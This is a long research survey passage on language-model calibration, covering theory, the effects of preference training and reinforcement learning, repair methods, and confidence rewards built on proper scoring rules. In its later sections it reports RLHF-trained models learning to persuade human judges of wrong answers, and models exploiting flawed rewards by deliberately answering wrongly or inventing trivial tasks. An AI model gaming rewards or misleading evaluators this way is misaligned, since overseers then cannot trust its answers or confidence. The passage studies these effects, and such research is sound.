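Suppose that a base model has 70% confidence on a large group of questions but its leading answer is correct on only 60% of them. A simple rule would improve its predictions. Whenever its confidence is 70%, it should scale down every reply that expresses the leading answer, so that their total falls to 60%, and scale up all other replies from 30% to 40%. The rule does not change the relative probabilities of different wordings of the leading answer, or of the other replies. The average prediction loss per question therefore falls by

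$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx0.023$$

Pretraining minimises this loss, so a well-trained model should already include the correction. Nakkiran's team prove this more generally. They consider rules that raise or lower the probability of the model's leading answer by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such rule can reduce its loss.

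The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which has some theoretical support but no full proof. It also requires an account of when a rule is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to move probability from Paris to Rome it must estimate, before each token, how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". The researchers prove that a small addition to the network could apply the rule if the model had these estimates, but not that training would produce that addition.

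The model therefore has to predict its own answer rather than the correct one. The argument also does not guarantee that confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones, since calibration does not require this.

Nakkiran's team drew three predictions from the theory:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, because they can usually predict what kind of answer they will give.
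- Post-training with RLHF, direct preference optimisation or correctness rewards may break calibration, because these methods do not minimise prediction loss. The theory allows calibration to survive them but gives no reason to expect it.
- Step-by-step reasoning may break calibration even in a base model, because the model can't tell where a long calculation will end before it has done it.

They tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained assistants were overconfident.

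Base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems were underconfident. The most common of their 50 answers to each problem was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 than that accuracy warranted.

To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the team also trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. The models whose answer distributions the add-ons predicted more accurately were also better calibrated.

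### Separating preference training from supervised tuning

Supervised tuning minimises prediction loss, as pretraining does, so on this theory it need not harm calibration. Nakkiran's team tested this on three versions of the small open model Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised instruction tuning called Zephyr, and a version of Zephyr also trained with direct preference optimisation. The model trained with direct preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

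This design isolates the effect of the preference stage, unlike the comparisons by Kadavath, OpenAI and Tian. However, it covers only one family of small models, and it uses direct preference optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, with preferences from another AI model instead of people. The comparison measured calibration error, so it does not show whether the model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones as well as it did before preference training.

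In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked how much of the damage to calibration comes from post-training and how much from the chat format. Researchers usually test base models on plain text, but people use post-trained models in a chat format, with special markers around each turn. A before-and-after comparison can therefore change the format along with the model. To separate the two effects, the team tested six base models on MMLU, then the post-trained version of each, both with and without the chat format.

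| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain text | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. The chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE and 1.1 to accuracy. Calibration therefore worsened even though the models answered more questions correctly. Post-training raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B by 2 points and that of Gemma 3 4B by 32, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the details of a developer's training method.

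The study attributes the 13 points to "instruction tuning", but the released models had gone through several kinds of post-training, so it can't show how much came from training on human preferences. Sanz-Guerrero's team cite a 2023 analysis in which Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning and synthetic training data were the main causes of poor calibration. That result does not necessarily contradict Nakkiran's theory, which predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data. Supervised tuning on a narrow set of examples could still make a model overconfident on other questions.

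### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero's team also found that a post-trained model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed each model an MMLU question with one of the four options given as the answer. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

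All six open models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high". Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher, by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same pattern, with confidence higher by 8, 11 and 22 points. The six open models also showed this pattern on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options.

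The researchers call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had grounds for. In the multiple-choice test, however, they placed all four options in the assistant's turn one after another, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the effect there comes from the label attached to an answer rather than from any memory of working it out.

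The study doesn't report AUROC, but a plot of the individual confidence figures hints at how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The figures for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in both versions. However, the model gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when they were presented as the user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as its own. A bias that raises the lowest figures most could make wrong answers harder to pick out.

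### Why the studies disagree about stated confidence

Tian's team found that stated percentages were better calibrated than sampled probabilities, but in the 2026 study stated percentages were far worse calibrated than token probabilities. With the chat format, the six post-trained models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.22 for token probabilities. Several differences between the studies' designs account for much of the disagreement in their results.

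The largest difference between the two studies is probably which answers they scored. Tian's team scored only the answer that the assistant gave, while Sanz-Guerrero's team asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong. An assistant that gets 80% of questions right and states 90% confidence in any answer it is shown would have an ECE of 0.10 on its own answers. Its ECE would be 0.65 on all four options, because only a quarter of them are correct.

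Token probabilities don't have this problem because the probabilities of A, B, C and D can't add up to more than 100%, so a model that puts too much on one option must put less on the others. Percentages that the model states separately have no such limit. When the researchers presented the options as the model's own answers, its total confidence in the four averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked.

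The studies also differed in when the model was asked for its confidence. Tian's best-known result comes from asking for an answer and a confidence percentage in the same reply. When the team asked for the percentage in a second turn, which is closer to the 2026 procedure, ChatGPT's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.068 to 0.131, barely better than the 0.140 of its sampled answers. On SciQ it rose from 0.234 to 0.340, worse than the sampled answers' 0.256.

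The studies also tested different models. Tian's team found the clearest gains in large commercial assistants and less consistent gains in Llama 2 70B Chat, the only open model in their study. The main 2026 experiments used six open models, two of which had only 4 billion parameters. Finally, the studies compared stated confidence with different baselines. Tian's team estimated probabilities from ten samples of free-form answers, while the 2026 study used exact token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

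The two findings are compatible because an assistant's stated percentage can be fairly realistic for the answer it has just given and still be much too high for an arbitrary answer that someone attributes to it. Neither study shows that stated confidence is better at picking out errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tested this directly, using AUROC averaged over five models. On every dataset, token probability and a measure based on the meanings of sampled answers both separated correct answers from wrong ones better than confidence expressed in words did.

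### Repairing calibration after training

A developer with a few hundred labelled questions can fit a temperature to a post-trained model, as Kadavath's team did. More recent methods try to find the temperature without labels by using the base model as a guide, since it is usually better calibrated.

An earlier method called DACA chooses the temperature that makes the assistant's confidence match the base model's, using only questions on which the two models agree. It excludes the others because post-training has changed the answer. If the assistant has learned to choose B where the base model chose C, the base model's low probability for B does not reliably indicate how often the assistant is right, and matching it would make the assistant underconfident.

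Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, try to use the other questions too. Their method, Dual-Align (DiCal in a later version), reads a provisional answer at each layer of the pre-trained and post-trained models and finds the layer where the two begin to diverge. It matches the models' final confidence when they diverge little, but when they diverge sharply it matches how steadily each model settles on its answer in the remaining layers. Both comparisons help set a single temperature, which the developer then applies to every question.

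On MMLU, this reduced the ECE of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 2.9%, compared with 7.8% for DACA and 1.5% for a temperature fitted with labels. For Gemma 3 27B, the ECE fell from 23.8% to 5.2%, about the same as with a temperature fitted with labels. The ECE of Qwen2.5 32B fell much less, from 11.3% to 9.2%. *SupportCal* (2026) also uses base models from other families as references, because comparing an assistant with its own base model worked less well for some assistants.

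These repairs support the view that much of the damage is sharpening. They are weaker evidence about whether the damage is uniform, since a temperature that works on average can still leave a model overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others. For Gemma, a single temperature left 5.2% error even with labels.

Sanz-Guerrero's team propose a correction that needs no fitting. They present the assistant's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. This brought the calibration of some post-trained models close to that of their base models.

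### Whether the ordering survives

Adjusting the temperature cannot help a model recognise its likely errors if training has left it equally confident in right and wrong answers. Several studies since 2024 have therefore directly measured how well post-trained models' confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the token probability of the chosen letter. Most of the models were overconfident. Among the ten most accurate, however, right answers had significantly higher probabilities than wrong ones in 99 of 100 tests. Average AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, whose accuracy on the questions was close to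 chance, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.82.

More accurate models had higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83, but they were not significantly better calibrated. The average AUROC was only 0.58 on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, although the models were about as accurate on it as on the other question sets.

Plaut's team then used the probabilities to decide when a model should decline. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and declining scored 0. Because the models were overconfident, the researchers chose a threshold for each model from 20 questions with known answers instead of using the theoretical threshold of two thirds. Despite the poor calibration, thresholds chosen from this small sample raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions from 1.7 to 27.0 and Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5.

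The team conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty without erasing it. Their results show that useful information remains, but the team tested no base models, so GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC of 0.86 could match its base model's or be well below it.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) describes one way post-training can destroy a confidence signal. Methods such as Nakkiran's measure confidence by how often sampled answers agree. On questions where a model gives the same answer every time, its confidence is 100% whether the answer is right or wrong, so the AUROC among those questions is exactly 0.5. Liu sampled ten answers to each of a set of TruthfulQA questions from the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 14B. All ten answers had the same meaning on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained version.

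Liu's comparison of training stages points to preference training as the main cause, but the effect in that comparison was small. In the Zephyr family, the share of questions with a single repeated answer was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised tuning and 4% after direct preference optimisation. For Tülu 3 after the same stage, it was 0.5%. The share also depends on how the researcher decides whether two answers mean the same thing. In Liu's main test, it was 40% when answers were compared by overlapping word pairs and 79% when they were compared by their numerical representations.

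Even on questions where the sampled answers had become identical, the token probabilities retained some information about errors. Token entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more alternatives, had an AUROC of only 0.60 on those questions. It was barely better than chance over TruthfulQA as a whole, at 0.52, but reached 0.72 on school mathematics. Preference training can therefore remove this information from the sampled answers and leave some in the token probabilities, so a low AUROC for sampled answers does not establish that the model has lost all of it.

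These results don't establish how much AUROC changes when only preference training is added to a model. The closest evidence is the selective accuracy that Tian's team measured for Llama 2 70B, but that measure depends on both overall accuracy and how well confidence ranks the answers, and the comparison combines the effects of RLHF and supervised tuning.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, ran the kind of comparison needed, but their reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers instead of answers people preferred. They trained separate copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating a stronger model's correct solutions, and another learned by reinforcement learning. Before each model started to reason, they measured how concentrated its probabilities were for the first token, and tested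 whether this predicted which problems it would solve.

The average AUROC was 0.59 for the original assistant, 0.53 for the copy that imitated solutions and 0.32 for the copy trained with the correctness reward. A figure below 0.5 is worse than chance and means that the model tended to be more confident on the problems it failed. Reversing the last copy's confidence scores would give 0.68, so they still carried information about correctness, but reinforcement learning had reversed their direction.

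The same model's confidence became useful once it had finished reasoning. Li's team sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, either among all of them or among the 10% with the highest average confidence. For the copy trained with the correctness reward, voting among only the most confident solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. For the original assistant, accuracy barely changed, from 46.2% to 46.4%.

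## Experiments that change the reward

Researchers can isolate the effect of the reward by training copies of one model on the same prompts with different rewards. Since 2024 several teams have run such experiments on small open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Most measured stated confidence, because a reward can act directly on a percentage that the model writes.

### Reward models that favour confident replies

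*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) traced part of the overconfidence to the reward model. Leng, Huang and colleagues took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set in which one response in each pair is known to be better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

Some pairs consisted of the same response twice, once with a high confidence figure and once with a low one. A reward model based on Llama 3 scored the high-confidence copy higher in 97% of cases when the response was the better one of its original pair, and in 94% when it was the worse one. The confidence figure could also outweigh the quality of the response. Without confidence figures, the reward model scored the better response higher in 83% of pairs, but this fell to 48% when the better response had a low figure and the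 worse one had a high figure.

The team tested two corrections, both for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. PPO-M corrects the reward model before training begins. The researchers make four versions of each pair, by giving the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ a high confidence figure $h$ and a low one $l$. They then adjust the existing reward model to minimise

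$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big)$$

The first term falls when a chosen response scores higher with high confidence than with low, and the second falls when a rejected response scores higher with low confidence than with high. Ordinary PPO then uses the corrected reward model. After the correction, the reward model gave the higher score to the high-confidence version for 64% of chosen responses and 38% of rejected ones. It had lost most of its bias toward high confidence, but it still linked confidence to quality only loosely.

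PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores:

1. The assistant answers and states a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1.
2. The training program removes the confidence figure, and the reward model scores the remaining text, which gives $\hat r$.
3. The program keeps a running average $\bar r$ of these scores.
4. The assistant receives the reward $\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$.

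If an answer scores 1 point above the average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward and stating 20% subtracts 0.6. For an answer 1 point below the average, the signs reverse.

Neither correction needs an answer key, because both use the reward model or the preference data to measure quality. However, neither rewards the model for stating an accurate probability. The PPO-C adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so a model that fully maximised this reward would state 100% for any answer it expected to score above average and 0% for any other, never a figure in between such as 60%.

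Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, starting from versions with instruction tuning but no RLHF, and tested them on six sets of questions. These are the averages over the six sets when the models reasoned step by step:

| Training | Llama: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Mistral: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.348 | 0.570 | 58.3% | 0.342 | 0.570 | 61.8% |
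| PPO | 0.298 | 0.579 | 64.4% | 0.337 | 0.557 | 63.4% |
| PPO, confidence requested | 0.348 | 0.538 | 63.9% | 0.333 | 0.554 | 63.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.256 | 0.573 | 66.1% | 0.272 | 0.602 | 63.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.208 | 0.575 | 65.8% | 0.296 | 0.596 | 64.3% |

On these averages, ordinary PPO did not harm calibration, although the paper describes it as harmful. It lowered Llama's ECE, probably because accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed high. The prompts in that run did not ask for confidence, so the reward model's bias towards high confidence had little opportunity to affect training. In the third row, some of the prompts did ask for it. Llama's ECE then rose back to 0.348 and its AUROC fell, as expected from the bias, although Mistral hardly changed.

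The fairest test of the reward compares PPO-M with the run in the third row, because the two used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. PPO-M lowered ECE by 0.09 for Llama and 0.06 for Mistral, and raised AUROC by about 0.04 and 0.05. In the paper's headline result, which comes from the same comparison, Llama's ECE on school mathematics fell from 0.255 to 0.191 and its accuracy rose from 74.3% to 77.0%.

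The corrections made the assistants less overconfident, but AUROC stayed near 0.6 or below, so they were still poor at picking out their errors. A version of PPO-M for direct preference optimisation (DPO) did better, reducing the average ECE of a Mistral assistant from 0.329 to 0.184 and raising its AUROC from 0.564 to 0.657. Extra training on the same data with the ordinary DPO loss gave an ECE of 0.241 and an AUROC of 0.609, so about half of the gain came from the data rather than the new loss.

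### Preference collapse

Token probabilities can become too extreme even if raters don't prefer confident language. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this to preference collapse, in which training shifts more probability to the preferred response than people's preferences justify. If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, the trained model may produce A in far more than 70% of the cases where it produces one of the two.

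The formula for the ideal trained model shows how this can happen. A reward model that fits these raters perfectly gives A a lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$. If the two responses start with equal probability, training multiplies the odds of A by

$$e^{\ln(0.7/0.3)/\beta}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, A gets 70% of the two responses' combined probability. With $\beta=0.5$ it gets 84%, and with $\beta=0.1$ it gets 99.98%. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model can thus turn a mild preference into near-certainty, even when raters are consistent and the reward model is accurate.

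Xiao and colleagues argue that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. They tested four assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three of them trained with DPO, and found ECEs of 14% to 20%. These figures do not show how common the problem is, because the team chose poorly calibrated assistants and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. They also did not vary the strength of preference training, so collapse is a plausible cause, but their experiments did not isolate it.

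Their remedy, supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions after preference training, reduced the four ECEs to between 2.4% and 6.5% and slightly raised accuracy. On a science exam that was not in the training data, ECE fell from 9–13% to 2–7%. For the Llama assistant, fine-tuning reduced ECE on familiar exams from 19.5% to 2.4%, while a fitted temperature reduced it only to 11.3%. If the miscalibration came only from uniform sharpening of the probabilities, the fitted temperature should have removed more of it. The study reports no AUROC, so it does not test whether the models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

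### Whether preference training makes errors more convincing

A reward based on human judgement can only penalise errors that people notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to notice. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

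For the reading task, they trained one model on a reward fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and another on a reward fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare assistants. They had too few human judgements of programs to do the same for programming, so they used a substitute that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people who checked programs in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

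People then judged 250 outputs from each model without knowing which model had produced them. They had 3 minutes for a reading question and 10 minutes for a program. Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. In the first reading experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. With the Chatbot Arena reward it rose from 47% to 70%, and in programming from 30% to 48%. If people catch fewer errors, a model needs less confidence for answering to earn more reward, on average, than abstaining.

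Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for actual correctness, using full test suites for the programs. Accuracy rose, and people accepted far fewer of the wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. The team concluded that the models had learned to persuade because those rewards were flawed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. Since they repeated only that experiment, they have not ruled out the effect elsewhere, but the original percentages are now weak evidence about normal RLHF. The human tests also did not measure the models' own confidence, and a model could produce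 more convincing errors without any signal that they were errors.

### Rewards for an honest percentage

A reward for accurate confidence should pay most when the model reports the true probability that its answer is right. Statisticians call such a reward a proper scoring rule. Suppose that an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, given the information the model has, and the model reports $q$. The Brier score becomes a reward if it is made negative, so that the model receives $-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. The expected reward is

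$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared difference is zero only when $q=p$, so an honest report is the single best choice.

For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, reporting 60% gives an average reward of $-0.6\times0.4^2-0.4\times0.6^2=-0.24$. Reporting 100% gives a reward of 0 when the answer is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, an average of $-0.40$. The grader only has to mark each answer right or wrong, without access to the true probability, because honest reports receive a higher average reward over many questions.

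Some penalties for bad confidence lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between the reported confidence and the outcome, without squaring, the average penalty at $p=0.6$ would be $0.6(1-q)+0.4q=0.6-0.2q$. This is 0.48 for an honest report of 60% but only 0.40 for a false report of 100%, so the model would learn to report 100%.

The logarithmic rule is also proper. The reward is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 0.92 at 60% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. To avoid infinite penalties, researchers in practice cap confidence just below 100%.

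### Training confidence in a fixed answer

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic rule to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions from TriviaQA. The model first wrote an answer, then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treated the answer as fixed and changed only the confidence step, so the model could not increase its reward by giving a different answer.

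| Confidence measure on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Token probability | 0.316 | 0.780 | 59.6% |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Separate probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 | 57.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.544 | 52.6% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

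Before training, the model gave most answers a confidence of 8 or more. Afterwards, its confidence scores covered a much wider range and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method in the table. The probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the network's internal activations, was about as well calibrated. The trained model and the probe both learned from answers marked right or wrong, while PPO-M and PPO-C learned from preferences. PPO-M and PPO-C were also less accurate, so comparing them with the other two doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

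The gains only partly carried over to other kinds of question. On MedQA, which contains medical exam questions, the trained model's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and its AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, which contains everyday reasoning questions, the model got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.543 to 0.639, but its calibration did not improve, with an ECE of 0.282 before training and 0.293 after.

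### Training answers and confidence together

Developers usually want reinforcement learning to improve answers as well as confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two aims in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2$$

With an honest report, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability that it is right. At $p=0.6$, the expected reward is 0.36 for an honest report and 0.20 for a claim of certainty. An ordinary correctness reward averages 0.6 in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to express doubt.

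The MIT team trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that some were much harder than others. The model reasoned about the question, answered it, analysed its uncertainty in words and then stated its confidence. The team trained a second copy on correctness alone. They tested both on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

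| Training and confidence measure | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
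| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness alone got 63% of its answers right. Its ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what it would score by claiming certainty every time. Its token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. On HotpotQA, then, the model still had information about its errors after training on the correctness reward, but its stated percentages did not reflect it. On the unfamiliar sets, RLCR's stated confidence was clearly the better signal.

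The RLCR model and the correctness-trained model differed in their prompts as well as their rewards, since only RLCR's prompt asked for an analysis of uncertainty. Damani and colleagues therefore tested each difference separately. Adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it from the RLCR model raised that model's ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward appears to have mattered far more than the prompt.

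A second experiment trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR and the correctness reward produced almost the same accuracy, about 73%, but ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, while AUROC was 0.67 and 0.47 respectively. Fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR raised AUROC to 0.78. However, it lowered accuracy on unfamiliar subjects to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

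With RLCR, the model's ECE on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21. The model could also give high confidence to several incompatible answers when asked the same question repeatedly. On HotpotQA, its confidence in the different answers added up to about 100%, as it should, but on other datasets the total was often higher.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

RLCR needs its correctness term. With the Brier reward alone, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest, at zero, when $p$ is 0 or 1. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Rewarding Doubt avoids this problem by fixing the answer before it trains the confidence.

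In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which combined rewards are safe from such exploitation. Their conditions are that higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one, that reporting confidence honestly is the best choice, and that the reward for an honest report never falls as the answer becomes more likely to be right. They then trained Qwen2.5 3B with rewards that meet these conditions and with rewards that do not.

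Doubling the Brier penalty violates the last condition. An honest report then earns $p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. Adding an unweighted logarithmic penalty to the correctness reward instead raises the break-even point to about 65%.

These are the accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs:

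| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The model was giving up on the questions it was least likely to get right, sometimes by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might take this for modesty even though the model would have got some of those questions right.

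The incentive did not always have this effect. On one set of mathematics problems, the model trained with the doubled penalty got 32% of the hard questions right, the same as the model trained on correctness alone, even though giving up on most of them would have earned more reward. On another set, its accuracy was almost zero at every level of difficulty. The formulas show which behaviour would earn the most reward, but a particular training run may not produce it.

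A safe reward can still push confidence in one direction. Tan's team compared several rewards under which honesty is best but the cost of a mistake depends on its direction. Suppose again that the true probability is 60%. The costs of reporting 20 points too much or too little, relative to an honest report, are:

| Reward | Cost of reporting 80% | Cost of reporting 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
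| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.077 | 0.038 |

A model that learned any of the last three rewards perfectly would report 60%. Real training is imperfect, so models should more often make the mistake that is penalised less. In the experiments, models trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence generally fell as the penalty for it rose. One model did not follow this pattern on difficult mathematics, which the researchers attribute to many replies in an invalid format.

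Meeting the conditions did not guarantee good answers either. On the easier problems in the difficult mathematics set, Qwen2.5 3B got 53% right when trained with the correctness reward but only 33% with the hybrid, even though the hybrid gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly. Tan and colleagues note that their results depend on how stable the training is.

### Rewarding agreement

All these rewards use outside judgement, from raters or an answer key. Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to avoid this in *KnowRL*. In their method, a model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so six "feasible" and two "infeasible" judgements give a reward of 0.75.

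The reward measures only how consistent the model's judgments are, because the model never attempts the tasks. If it judges a task feasible all eight times, it earns the full reward even if it would fail every time. The model also exploited the reward by generating tasks that were trivially easy or plainly impossible, so the researchers had to filter out some tasks, such as those that mentioned images or video.

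Over 30 rounds, agreement between the tasks Llama 3.1 8B generated and its later judgements of them rose from 33.6% to 43.0%. On SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. The second result suggests that the model learned more than to agree with itself. But the study did not test whether the model could recognise answerable questions it would get wrong, which is different from recognising that a question has no answer.

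### The obstacle and the signal

In the HotpotQA experiment, the model's stated confidence was uninformative after training with one reward and useful after training with another, although the algorithm and starting model were the same. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to express doubt, and the main obstacle in that experiment was a reward that gave no credit for doing so.

The case is weaker for human preferences. Leng's corrections to the preference reward can reduce overconfidence, but in most runs the models remained poor at picking out errors. None of these studies compared ordinary raters with raters who had an answer key, which would directly test whether errors missed by raters are the cause. Developers also can't simply replace preferences with a proper scoring rule, because many requests, such as those for advice or a summary, have no answer that a program can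 mark as right.

A model's success under a proper scoring rule doesn't show how it arrives at its percentages. The reward depends only on the percentage and whether the answer is correct, so it is unaffected by whether the model based its estimate on general difficulty, its track record or its own processing of the question.

Difficulty is especially easy to judge in HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, since any careful reader can see that a necessary fact is absent. Tan's correctness-trained model answered 62.7% of easy questions, 42.5% of medium questions and 21.0% of hard questions correctly. Suppose that the three groups are equal in size and that an outsider knows only which group each question belongs to. By using the group's average accuracy as the confidence for every answer, the outsider would get an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.69. RLCR reached the same AUROC on its own version of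 the task. The models and data differ, so the match does not show that RLCR relied on difficulty, but a score this high requires no information about the model's own state.

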